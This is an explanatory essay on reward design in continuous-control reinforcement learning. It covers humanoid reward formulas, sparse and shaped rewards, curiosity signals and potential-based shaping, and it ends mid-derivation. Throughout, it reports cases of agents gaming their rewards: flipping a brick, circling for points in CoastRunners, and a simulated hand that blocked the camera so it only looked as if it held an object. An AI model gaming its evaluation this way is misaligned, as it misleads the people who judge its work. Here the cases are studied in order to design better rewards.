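# Reward specification in continuous control: why hand-designed rewards misfire, and auxiliary tasks and curiosity as alternatives

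## How a physics-based agent is trained and what its reward contains

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing at that moment. Over many repetitions, it shifts toward behaviour that collects higher rewards. In continuous control, the agent moves a body, in a physics simulator or in the real world, through real-valued actions such as the torques at its joints. Typical goals are walking, grasping and stacking. Reward specification is the job of writing the formula that produces the reward.

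*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) contrasts locomotion with Atari and board games. The games come with a well-defined quantity to maximise, such as a score, while for locomotion the right reward is unclear, and optimising a naive one can produce results its designer did not expect. A simulator can report a body's position, its speed and every force on its feet, but none of these quantities measures walking, so the designer combines them into a reward that stands in for it. Heess and colleagues call the resulting successes brittle because even a slight change to the reward can lead to unexpected results.

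### The control loop

A simulator moves time forward in small steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation and computes an action from it. The simulator then works out how the body moves under that action and returns the next observation and a reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and it is now almost always a neural network.

*Humanoid* is a standard example from Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments maintained by the Farama Foundation. According to its documentation, an action is 17 numbers, one torque for each motorised joint axis, each between −0.4 and 0.4. An observation is 348 numbers. Of these, 22 describe the body's height, orientation and joint angles, 23 describe the corresponding velocities, and the rest cover inertias, the velocities of body parts, motor forces and contact forces. Each step lasts 0.015 seconds,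 so the policy acts about 67 times a second.

A policy's action is often a torque, but it can also be a target angle for each joint. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) compared the two. When the policy outputs target angles, a simple low-level controller computes each joint's torque as τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d·q̇, where q is the joint's current angle, q̄ its target, q̇ its velocity, and k_p and k_d are constants the designer sets by hand. In the paper's set-up, the policy issued targets at 60 Hz, the controller ran at 300 Hz, and the physics simulation ran at 1,200 Hz.

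An episode is one run from a starting pose until the body falls or time runs out, usually after 1,000 steps. Some bodies, such as the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a flat two-legged runner, have no falling condition, so their episodes always last until the time limit. The two endings need different treatment. After a fall there is no more reward to collect, but the time limit is only the experimenter's cut-off, and a body still running at that point would have collected more. Reda and colleagues found that results improve markedly when the learning algorithm includes an estimate of this missing reward, especially for bodies that often reach the limit.

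Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 0.99 in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, as did Reda and colleagues. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. For the Gymnasium humanoid, 100 steps last 1.5 seconds. Lee (2026) stresses in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the discount factor is part of the objective, so changing it changes what the designer has asked for.

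In policy gradient methods, the policy network outputs a probability distribution over actions, typically a mean and a spread for each joint. The agent samples its actions from this distribution, which makes it try new things. Afterwards the algorithm compares the return R that followed each action with a baseline b, roughly the return normally expected from that situation, and shifts the network's parameters in proportion to (R − b). Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others less probable. The update uses no knowledge of the physics, and its only information about the goal comes from R.

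### A locomotion reward, term by term

The Gymnasium humanoid has the goal of walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. Its reward at each step is:

r = 5 + 1.25·v − 0.1·‖a‖² − c

The agent receives a survival bonus of 5 for every step in which the body has not fallen. The test for falling is crude. The body counts as fallen, and the episode ends, when the height of the torso leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. The forward speed v is the distance the centre of mass moved along one fixed axis during the step, divided by the step's duration. The control cost, 0.1·‖a‖², is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the 17 action values, and it discourages violent movement. The last term, c, penalises large contact forces, with a weight of 5×10⁻⁷.

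As an invented example, suppose the centre of mass moves forward 1.8 centimetres in one 0.015-second step while every joint applies a torque of 0.2. The speed is 1.2 metres per second, which adds 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 to the reward. The squared torques sum to 17 × 0.04 = 0.68, so the control cost is 0.068. Leaving out the contact term, the reward for the step is 5 + 1.5 − 0.068 = 6.432. A humanoid that stands still, holding its posture with torques of 0.1, receives 5 − 0.017 = 4.983, so walking at a decent pace raises the reward by less than a third. Effort hardly matters at these settings, since all 17 joints straining at their limits would subtract 0.272 per step, which an extra 0.22 metres per second would offset.

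Over a whole episode, 1,000 such walking steps add up to an undiscounted return of 6,432. A humanoid that walks equally well but falls after 200 steps, or three seconds, collects 1,286, a fifth as much. With γ = 0.99, the two returns measured from the start are 643 and 557, so the fall lowers the return by only about 13%. The gap widens as the fall approaches. Ten steps before it, the humanoid that will fall has a remaining discounted return of roughly 60, compared with 643 for the one that keeps walking. Ending the episode therefore acts as a penalty even though the reward formula contains no term for falling, and the size of the penalty depends on both the survival bonus and the discount factor.

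The formula has no terms for how the humanoid uses its legs and arms, whether it alternates steps, or which way its body faces, so a normal way of walking may or may not emerge in training. The code has not always matched the formula. The Farama Foundation records a bug in version 4 of the task that kept the contact cost at zero, and until version 5 the humanoid received its survival bonus even on steps when it was no longer upright.

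Other researchers have written rewards for much the same goal, but with terms in very different proportions. The table leaves out smaller penalties, such as those for contact and sideways motion.

| Humanoid reward | Forward term | Control cost | Survival bonus | Forward speed worth as much as the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | v | 0.0005·‖a‖² | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| Heess and colleagues | v, usually capped at 4 m/s | 0.02·‖a‖² | 0.02 | about 0.02 m/s |
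| Farama Foundation | 1.25·v | 0.1·‖a‖² | 5 | 4 m/s |

The values in the last column can be compared across bodies and span a factor of 200, unlike the control costs, which are not directly comparable because the bodies and the scales of their actions differ. Heess and colleagues say their own rewards differ between bodies because they adapted earlier published formulas, not because they tuned them carefully. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a control-cost weight of zero when prototyping a new robot, raising it as needed, and setting the permitted height range to suit the robot. Its example, a four-legged machine, uses a weight of 0.001 and a height range of 0.48 to 0.68.

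These coefficients set how the designer's goals trade off against each other. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* returns forward speed and control cost as two separate numbers, which a user can combine with the weights 1.25 and 0.1 to recover the standard task. The designer has to choose these weights because physics does not determine them. Predicting what happens when they are somewhat off requires working out which behavior maximizes the whole sum, since inspecting each term separately is not enough. For example, a large enough survival bonus can make standing still attractive.

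### Sparse rewards and shaping

One way to avoid weighting reward terms against each other is to reward only success. A sparse reward gives, say, 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. This is hard to get wrong because it nearly restates the task, but the agent often learns nothing from it.

In their benchmark, Duan and colleagues put a simulated swimmer or four-legged "ant" in a maze and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal region and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm that ran scored an average of 0.0, the same as random actions. The update rule explains why. If no episode reaches the goal, every return R is zero, the baseline b is also zero, and (R − b) is zero for every action the agent took. The policy therefore isn't updated, however close the episodes came to the goal.

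Even a long training run may never reach the goal. The training runs allowed 500 rounds of 50,000 simulated steps, or 25 million steps, which makes about 50,000 full-length episodes. If random actions reach the goal less than once in 50,000 episodes, the agent may well finish training without a success. On open ground, with a reward for forward speed at every step, the best algorithm brought the same ant to an average return of 730, against 13 for random actions. The maze also requires navigation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sparse rewards. But the ant in the maze had to learn to walk with no reward for walking, and that alone was probably enough to make it fail.

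Designers usually make learning easier by adding shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for partial progress. In a reaching task, the designer rewards the agent for getting closer to the target. In block stacking, the designer might reward grasping and lifting as well as the finished stack. Lee recommends dense progress rewards when successes are rare, because they give the agent something to learn from early on and make it easier to work out which actions mattered. He also warns that every reward term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, a poor scale or a forgotten failure condition can let the agent earn high returns without completing the task.

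Even a sensible measure of progress can temporarily reward the wrong behavior. In Mountain Car, an old test problem that Duan and colleagues also used, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between the slopes to escape a valley, and its reward rises with its height. They note that before the car first escapes, a locally optimal solution is to drive to the point closest to the target and stay there. The car must back away from that point to escape, but doing so initially lowers its reward.

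The designer therefore chooses between a reward that captures the task exactly but rarely gives the agent feedback and one that gives frequent feedback but only approximates the task. This trade-off is why researchers are interested in training signals from outside the task.

### Signals that do not depend on the task

An environment-independent signal is a training signal computed only from the agent's own observations, actions and learned models, with no reference to a task or particular environment. Most of the humanoid's reward doesn't meet this definition. The forward speed term favors one direction in one world, and the survival bonus requires a height range chosen for one body. The control cost does meet it, since it depends only on the agent's actions, but it is useless on its own because the agent maximizes this term by going completely limp.

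The better-known candidates reward some form of novelty or surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. *RIDE* (2020) describes a version in which the agent first compresses each observation into a shorter list of learned features, φ. The reward is then proportional to ‖φ̂ − φ‖², the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next state. A reward that the agent computes for itself in this way is called intrinsic, while the task reward is called extrinsic.

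Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, give a general form that covers 24 such rewards:

r_int = g(φ_t, a_t, φ_{t+1}; M_t)

The intrinsic reward function g takes as inputs the agent's features before and after a step, the action between them, and M_t, which is anything else the method stores, such as a memory of recent states. The function may also contain learned predictors. A task reward normally depends only on the transition. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction, allowing the intrinsic reward to depend on the agent's internal representations and model as well. The 24 intrinsic rewards are grouped by what they reward. Curiosity rewards are given for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, entropy rewards for visits to rarely seen states, and competency rewards for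 behaviour whose outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart.

Researchers put these signals to three different uses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An auxiliary task gives the network that produces the actions something else to learn, such as predicting or reconstructing observations, without changing the reward. Because the two tasks share layers, training on one changes the features available to the other. DreamerV3, the agent Keller and colleagues build on, for example, learns to reconstruct the current observation from its internal state. The task reward still determines the score for behaviour, so an auxiliary task can speed up learning but cannot correct a badly written reward.

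Adding the signal to the reward as a bonus changes what the agent maximises. *RIDE* writes the sum as r = r_e + ω·r_i, where r_e is the task reward, r_i is the intrinsic reward and ω is a weight. This would matter a great deal in the maze, where r_e is zero everywhere, because r_i still differs between episodes, so (R − b) no longer vanishes and the policy gets a non-zero update. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) also credits novelty bonuses with better sample efficiency where rewards are sparse, meaning the agent needs less practice for the same result. However, ω is another weight that the designer must set by hand. If it is too large and the novelty does not wear off, the agent may get more reward from exploring than from finishing the task.

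The intrinsic reward can also replace the task reward for a phase, an approach called reward-free pretraining. Keller and colleagues let their agents explore simulated bodies for a million steps using only the intrinsic reward, then measured how well the resulting world model supported particular tasks, either immediately or after some practice. A mistake in the task reward cannot distort behaviour during the exploratory phase, but someone must still specify afterwards which of the many things the agent can do is wanted. Pretraining may make that specification easier by bringing a sparse reward within reach.

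In all three uses, the formula is general, but the values it produces depend on the agent and its environment. Prediction error for a humanoid depends on how its body moves, what the floor is like and which sensors feed the model. A squared error computed directly on the 348 raw observations would mix joint angles in radians with contact forces in newtons. Large forces could easily outweigh the angles, so an agent rewarded for that error would have reason to seek out hard impacts. Rescaling the inputs or learning features first changes which events count as surprising, and so does replacing the joint sensors with a camera. Keller and colleagues found no single intrinsic reward that was best across environments, senses and ways of representing observations. A designer who uses an intrinsic reward doesn't have to describe the task, but still chooses the body, the sensors and the features, which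 determine much of what the agent is rewarded for exploring.

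## What trained agents did instead of the task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) had to choose between a sparse reward and a shaped one when they trained a simulated robot arm to stack toy bricks. This is the best-documented case of rewards misfiring in continuous control, because the paper gives the reward formulas, compares four rewards on the same task and lists the failures the team encountered. Most other cases come from blog posts and collections of anecdotes.

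Researchers call many of these behaviours specification gaming, meaning that the agent scores highly on the written reward without doing what the designer intended. But odd behaviour can have causes other than a wrong reward formula. The designer may have assumed something false about the physics, or the search may have settled early on a poor behaviour even though the reward was fine.

### Stacking one brick on another

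The policy sets the velocities of the arm's six joints and the gripper's three fingers. Two Duplo bricks lie on a table, and the agent has 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds) to pick one up and stack it on the other.

Popov and colleagues divided the task into stages. At each step the agent receives only the value for the most advanced stage it has reached: 0.125 if the point between its fingertips is inside a box around the first brick, 0.25 if that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.0 if the bricks are stacked. The researchers trained ten agents, with different initial networks, on each of four rewards.

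| Reward | Near the brick | Brick lifted | Bricks stacked | Result on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | No learning |
| Grasp shaping | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp shaping | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp sooner, but not to stack |
| Full composite | rises to 0.125 | 0.25, rising to 0.5 | 1 | Learned to stack |

The full composite reward uses distance to reward progress between stages. Before the lift, the agent receives 0.125·(1 − tanh²(w₁d₁)), where d₁ is the distance from the fingertips to the brick and w₁ sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. After the lift, it receives 0.25 + 0.25·(1 − tanh²(w₂d₂)), where d₂ is the distance from the brick to the stacking site on top of the other brick. Carrying the brick to that site therefore raises the reward from about 0.25 towards 0.5. The formula in the appendix calculates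 d₂ using the position of the fingertips instead of the stacking site, presumably a misprint. The same error in the code would have rewarded the arm for holding the brick, with nothing extra for carrying it anywhere.

Popov and colleagues ran into three failures before they found a reward that worked, and they show them in a video. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. Those rewards depend on where the hand and the brick are, so a grip that blocks the next stage can satisfy them as well as a useful one.

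In another case, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The values in the table suggest that the agent failed to find the better behaviour, even though the reward favoured it. Holding the brick for all 150 steps at 0.25 gives a total of 37.5, while stacking it halfway through gives 75 from the second half alone. But to get from holding to stacking, the agent has to pass through a dip in reward, as the car does in Mountain Car. However, the paper doesn't give the values used when the failure occurred, and an earlier version of the reward may have made holding the brick the better choice.

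In the best-known failure, an agent flipped a brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues say only that the agent got a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a Google Brain researcher, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, both report that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over raises that face by the height of the brick, with no need to pick it up. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to leave out before anyone has seen the failure.

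Popov and colleagues also trained agents without shaping. They started each episode at a random point along a successful run by a controller they had already trained, so some episodes began close to the finished stack. With these starting points, every agent learned the task from the sparse reward within a million steps. The same reward had produced no learning from the ordinary starting position, so the reward formula did not cause the earlier failure. This method needs a human demonstrator or a controller that can already do the task, and a designer facing a new task may have neither.

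### Formulas that measured the wrong thing

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward instead of designing one. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

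Comparing the scores for circling and finishing the course helps to distinguish a wrong reward formula from a failed search. OpenAI reports that circling in the lagoon earned more than the agent could have earned by finishing the course normally. The score therefore ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order, and a better learning algorithm would only have found the lagoon sooner. Krakovna and colleagues class the target points as a shaping reward, and note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it takes a particular form, called potential-based. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, attributes some of the problem to the track. The agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon, so reading the reward formula alone would not have revealed the problem.

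A scoring formula can misfire in even more ways when bodies evolve along with their controllers. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, bred simulated creatures made of blocks, testing several hundred at a time and copying the best with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, reports that Sims scored movement on land by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

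Height was rewarded because a taller body moves farther when it falls. If a uniform pole 10 metres tall topples about its base, its centre of mass ends up 5 metres to the side, which averages roughly 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. A pole twice as tall averages twice the speed, and neither needs a working controller. The simulated physics was correct. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before its movement began to count.

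Lehman and colleagues describe a similar failure by Peter Krcah, who bred creatures for jumping. He first scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Its measured jumps were nearly ten times better than before. As with the flipped brick, the formula measured the height of one part of the body, and that part was easier to raise by turning the body over than by jumping.

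Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to follow velocity commands, including the command to stand still. The reward for following commands was exp(−‖c − v‖²/σ²), where c is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity and σ is 0.5. When told to stand still, the humanoid crept forward every time. The formula gives 1 for standing still, 0.96 for drifting at 0.1 metres per second and 0.85 at 0.2. Because the curve is flat at its peak, a slight drift barely lowers the reward, and any small benefit of moving, such as easier balance, outweighs the loss. Bora added a penalty of 1.5·|v| for commands to stand still, which is 0.15 at 0.1 metres per second, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

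The same humanoid also learned to keep its waist twisted at the 45-degree limit on every step. Bora had removed the penalty on waist rotation because the configuration he was copying came from a robot that turns with its hips, which left the reward ignoring that joint. The twisted policy had better training statistics than the corrected one. It fell in 2.8% of cases rather than 5.3%, and its logged reward was 27.4 rather than 25.7, so a designer who looked only at these numbers would have kept it. These results come from one series of training runs on one simulated robot, but Bora gives the formula, the failure and the effect of the repair, which most accounts of such behaviour do not.

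A reward can also go wrong when people judge the behaviour instead of writing a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and choose the better one, and a network learns a reward from their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated hand, trained this way to grasp an object, that moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges saw a flat image from a single viewpoint, which made a real grasp hard to distinguish from an apparent one. This behaviour required no intent to deceive, because clips that looked like a grasp won the comparisons and the learned reward rose accordingly. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

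Vision models can now take the place of the human judges. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task using several learned reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward-8B. Success rose, but so did the rate of failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Training on a ground-truth reward raised success without raising the rate of these failures. The task, layout and learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the difference came from the reward. Three further training runs per reward gave the same pattern. A misspecified reward can therefore reinforce both intended and unintended behaviour, a problem that reporting only the success rate would have missed here.

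### False assumptions about the physics

A reward formula can be right for the physical world and still fail in a simulator that gets the physics wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's swimming creatures swam unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts. His simulator first used the Euler method, which moves a body forward in short straight steps and becomes inaccurate when motion is fast. The accumulated errors gave the creatures extra energy. Some of the jumping creatures struck two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

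Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so coarse that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The force that pushed them back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

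Krakovna and colleagues illustrate simulator bugs with a much less well-documented example. A simulated walker was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Their source is a 2019 Code Bullet video, *AI Learns to Walk*. They argue that such cases matter outside simulation because real systems also have bugs, and the underlying fault is a false assumption that the designer didn't notice making.

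Developers of physical robots still run into this problem. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a walking robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports that a policy got high rewards in simulation by switching the motors between extremes so that the feet jittered rapidly. The paper gives this as an example of how a policy can exploit contact or motion that the simulator models badly.

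A simulator can be a neural network trained on recordings of a robot to predict what happens next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined such networks for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The training data contained 10,000 recorded moments of walking and no falls. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the simulators that used a single network, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside them. Even when the researchers supplied the true history leading up to a fall, these simulators predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. A reward that discourages falling has little effect in a simulator that can hardly represent a fall, however carefully the designer sets the reward's weight.

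A designer can also ask for a motion that is physically impossible. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg and rewarded it for following a reference motion he had written by hand. Each joint angle was within its limits, but in the lifted pose the body's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would fall. The trained policy kept both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, but none produced a lift.

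Bora's training statistics also did not reveal this failure. The difficulty of the motion increased automatically whenever the average error across joints and time was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the recorded average was only 0.06 to 0.07 because it included joints that hardly had to move. Bora then rewrote the reference motion so that the body leaned over the supporting leg, which brought the centre of mass to within 0.02 metres of the foot. Playing this motion directly through the joints, with no learned contribution, kept the foot off the ground throughout. Adjusting the reward could not have solved the problem, because the original reference motion was at fault.

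### Searches that settled too early

Irpan shows a training run in which the Half Cheetah, rewarded for forward speed, learned to move forward on its back. A fall doesn't end the episode in this task, and the reward for speed is the same in any posture.

Irpan guesses at what happened. During random exploration, falling forward earned more than standing still, so the policy came to fall forward consistently. From there, one burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward, so the policy learned to backflip consistently. Once the body regularly ended up on its back, small changes that helped it move in that position were easier to find than the long sequence of actions needed to get up and run. This is a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes only make worse although a much better one exists. Irpan doesn't report what upright running would have earned in the same set-up,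 so calling this a local optimum depends on his judgement that running would have earned more.

His other example is a two-jointed arm that should reach for a target. The initial network happened to produce extreme outputs, which set the arm spinning. Stopping it would have taken several exploratory actions in a row, and it kept spinning for the rest of training. The reward penalized distance to the target and included a small control cost, and other runs learned the task with the same reward.

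*Trajectory First* (2025) gives firmer evidence because one of its experiments keeps the reward fixed and changes the search. The task was to press a button with a simulated robot, and the researchers deliberately set the penalty for collisions far too high. Policies trained with an existing method, Domino, avoided the object entirely and ended with returns near zero. The researchers' own method first finds a region of high reward and starts training from there, and all of its policies pressed the button and earned much higher returns. Avoiding the object was therefore not the best behaviour under that reward. Domino failed because the excessive penalty made the better behaviour hard to find and its search was too weak to find it.

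Irpan argues that these failures are much more common than specification gaming, and writes that "Reward hacking is the exception." His best support is a set of ten runs on the Pendulum task, where the agent must balance a pole upright and the reward rises smoothly as the pole approaches the vertical. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Three failed, and Irpan remarks that a 30% failure rate counts as working. He also cites published results on a version of Half Cheetah with a sparser reward, where about a quarter of the runs stayed close to zero. The successful and failed runs of each task used the same reward, so a wrong formula cannot by itself explain the failures. These figures show that searches often fail, but Irpan has no matching count for specification gaming, so his comparison of the two rests on experience.

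### Why case reports give no frequency

The published collections contain only the behaviours someone found worth reporting. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32, which they describe as a greatest-hits selection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and contributions. Of the 26 stories in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues obtained 16 directly from the researchers and took the others from public accounts. None of these collections includes a count of the training runs that went as intended, so they cannot be used to calculate how often training goes wrong. They also cannot show whether the problem is growing, since a longer list may only mean that more people are training agents or writing down what happens.

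Lehman and colleagues suspect that digital evolution most often surprises researchers when what they select for differs from what they intend. This is compatible with Irpan's view, though the two may seem opposed, because a creature that somersaults usually makes a better story than an arm that flails until training ends.

Some cases are also explained less fully than others. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Dennis and colleagues in which one network chose the forces that disturbed two simulated robots. It was rewarded for the difference between the robots' scores, which should have encouraged challenges that were hard but solvable. Instead, the network appeared to push one robot much harder than the other, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. Details can also change in retelling. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and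 place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games, whereas OpenAI ran it through its own software, Universe.

Several popular stories have no traceable source. Irpan repeats three that he heard in conversations and talks, and cautions that he has seen no video of any of them. In one, a simulated hand was supposed to hammer in a nail. Its reward depended on how far the nail moved, and it punched the nail in instead of using the hammer. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another, an arm was supposed to reach a point above a table, but the programmer had defined the point relative to the table and had not fixed the table in place. The arm knocked the table over, and the target landed next to the arm.

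In the last story, an agent learned to leave a room as quickly as possible because leaving ended the episode without a penalty, while staying mostly brought negative rewards. Whether or not this happened as told, the arithmetic makes it plausible. For example, with a reward of −0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying indefinitely is worth about −10 and leaving at once about 0. The humanoid's survival bonus had the opposite effect, since ending an episode meant losing future rewards.

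## Why a slightly wrong reward can change the best behaviour

Training searches for the behaviour with the highest return, so a reward formula affects the result by how it ranks whole behaviours. A small change to the formula shifts each return slightly. If the best two behaviours have nearly equal returns, that shift can swap their ranking, and the new best behaviour can look nothing like the old one.

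### A coefficient that flips the gait

Suppose a four-legged robot can gallop at speed 6 with effort 4, walk at speed 2 with effort 1, or stand still. Its reward at each step is its speed minus α times its effort, where α is the weight on the control cost. Standing still earns a reward of 0.

| α | Gallop (6 − 4α) | Walk (2 − α) | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Gallop |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Gallop |
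| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Walk |
| 2.1 | −2.4 | −0.1 | Stand still |

The gallop and the walk earn the same reward when 6 − 4α = 2 − α, which gives α = 4/3. Raising α from 1.3 to 1.4, a change of less than 8%, therefore switches the best gait from the gallop to the walk, which is a third as fast. The highest available reward falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, so a designer who watched the return alone could miss the change of gait.

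Whether the flip is harmful depends on what the designer wanted. If 1.3 was exactly the right weight on effort, the walk earns 0.7 per step where the gallop would have earned 0.8, a loss of 0.1. If the written reward never differs from the intended one by more than ε at any step, it can overrate one behaviour by ε and underrate another by ε, so optimising it loses at most 2ε per step. But designers rarely have an exact weight in mind, and if the aim was speed, the robot has lost two thirds of it. The bound also doesn't help when the error is large in a few situations, as it was for the brick whose bottom face rose when the arm turned it over.

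Suppose the robot can also trot at speed 4. If the trot takes an effort of 2, it is the best gait for every α between 1 and 2, so changing α from 1.3 to 1.4 does not change the best gait. If the trot requires an effort of 3, no value of α makes it best, because it beats the gallop only when α is above 2 and the walk only when α is below 1. A designer who wants that trot has to change the formula itself, for example to reward closeness to a target speed.

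### A survival bonus that stalls the search

A reward can rank the best behaviour first and still make it hard to find. Suppose, again as an invention, that the robot receives its speed plus a survival bonus b at each step, and that an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. Standing still earns 1000b. A gait of speed 1 that lasts T steps earns T(1 + b), which is more only if

T > 1000b / (1 + b)

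For b = 1, the gait has to last more than 500 steps to earn more than standing still, and for b = 5, more than 833. A gait that lasts the whole episode earns 1,000 more than standing still whatever the bonus is, so the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best. But early in training, a gait might last only 100 steps. With b = 5 it earns 600, against 5,000 for standing still, and a gait four times as long still earns only 2,400. An agent that has already learned to stand would have to accept less reward for most of the time it spends learning to walk.

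This threshold varies widely across the published humanoid rewards. For a gait of speed 1, it is 20 steps with Heess and colleagues' reward, 167 with Duan and colleagues' and 800 with Gymnasium's.

Discounting lowers the threshold because it gives little weight to rewards late in the episode. With γ = 0.99, the gait needs to last only ln(1 + b) / (−ln γ) steps, which is 69 for b = 1 and 179 for b = 5. The same bonus can therefore hold back one learning algorithm more than another.

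The best behaviour does change if walking never becomes fully safe. Suppose the best gait the robot can learn has a 0.2% chance of a fall at every step. On average, it lasts about 432 steps and earns 865 with b = 1, less than the 1,000 for standing still. Standing still then maximises the reward the designer wrote, so improving the search will not produce a walk. Walking becomes the best behaviour again once b drops below about 0.76.

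### The bicycle that rode in circles

Shaping rewards can move the optimum much further. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to both balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

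Circling earned reward because only movement towards the goal counted. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings the rider about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and the other half takes it 60 metres away, so each 188-metre lap earns as much reward as 60 metres of real progress. That is about a third of the reward per metre of riding straight, but riding straight stops earning reward at the goal, while circling can continue for as long as the rider stays upright.

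Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last one, which reaches the goal and gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each pair of moves back and forth gives 1. Without discounting, repeating that pair forever gives more total reward than any finite trip to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the pair totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer changed the reward.

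Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

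[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

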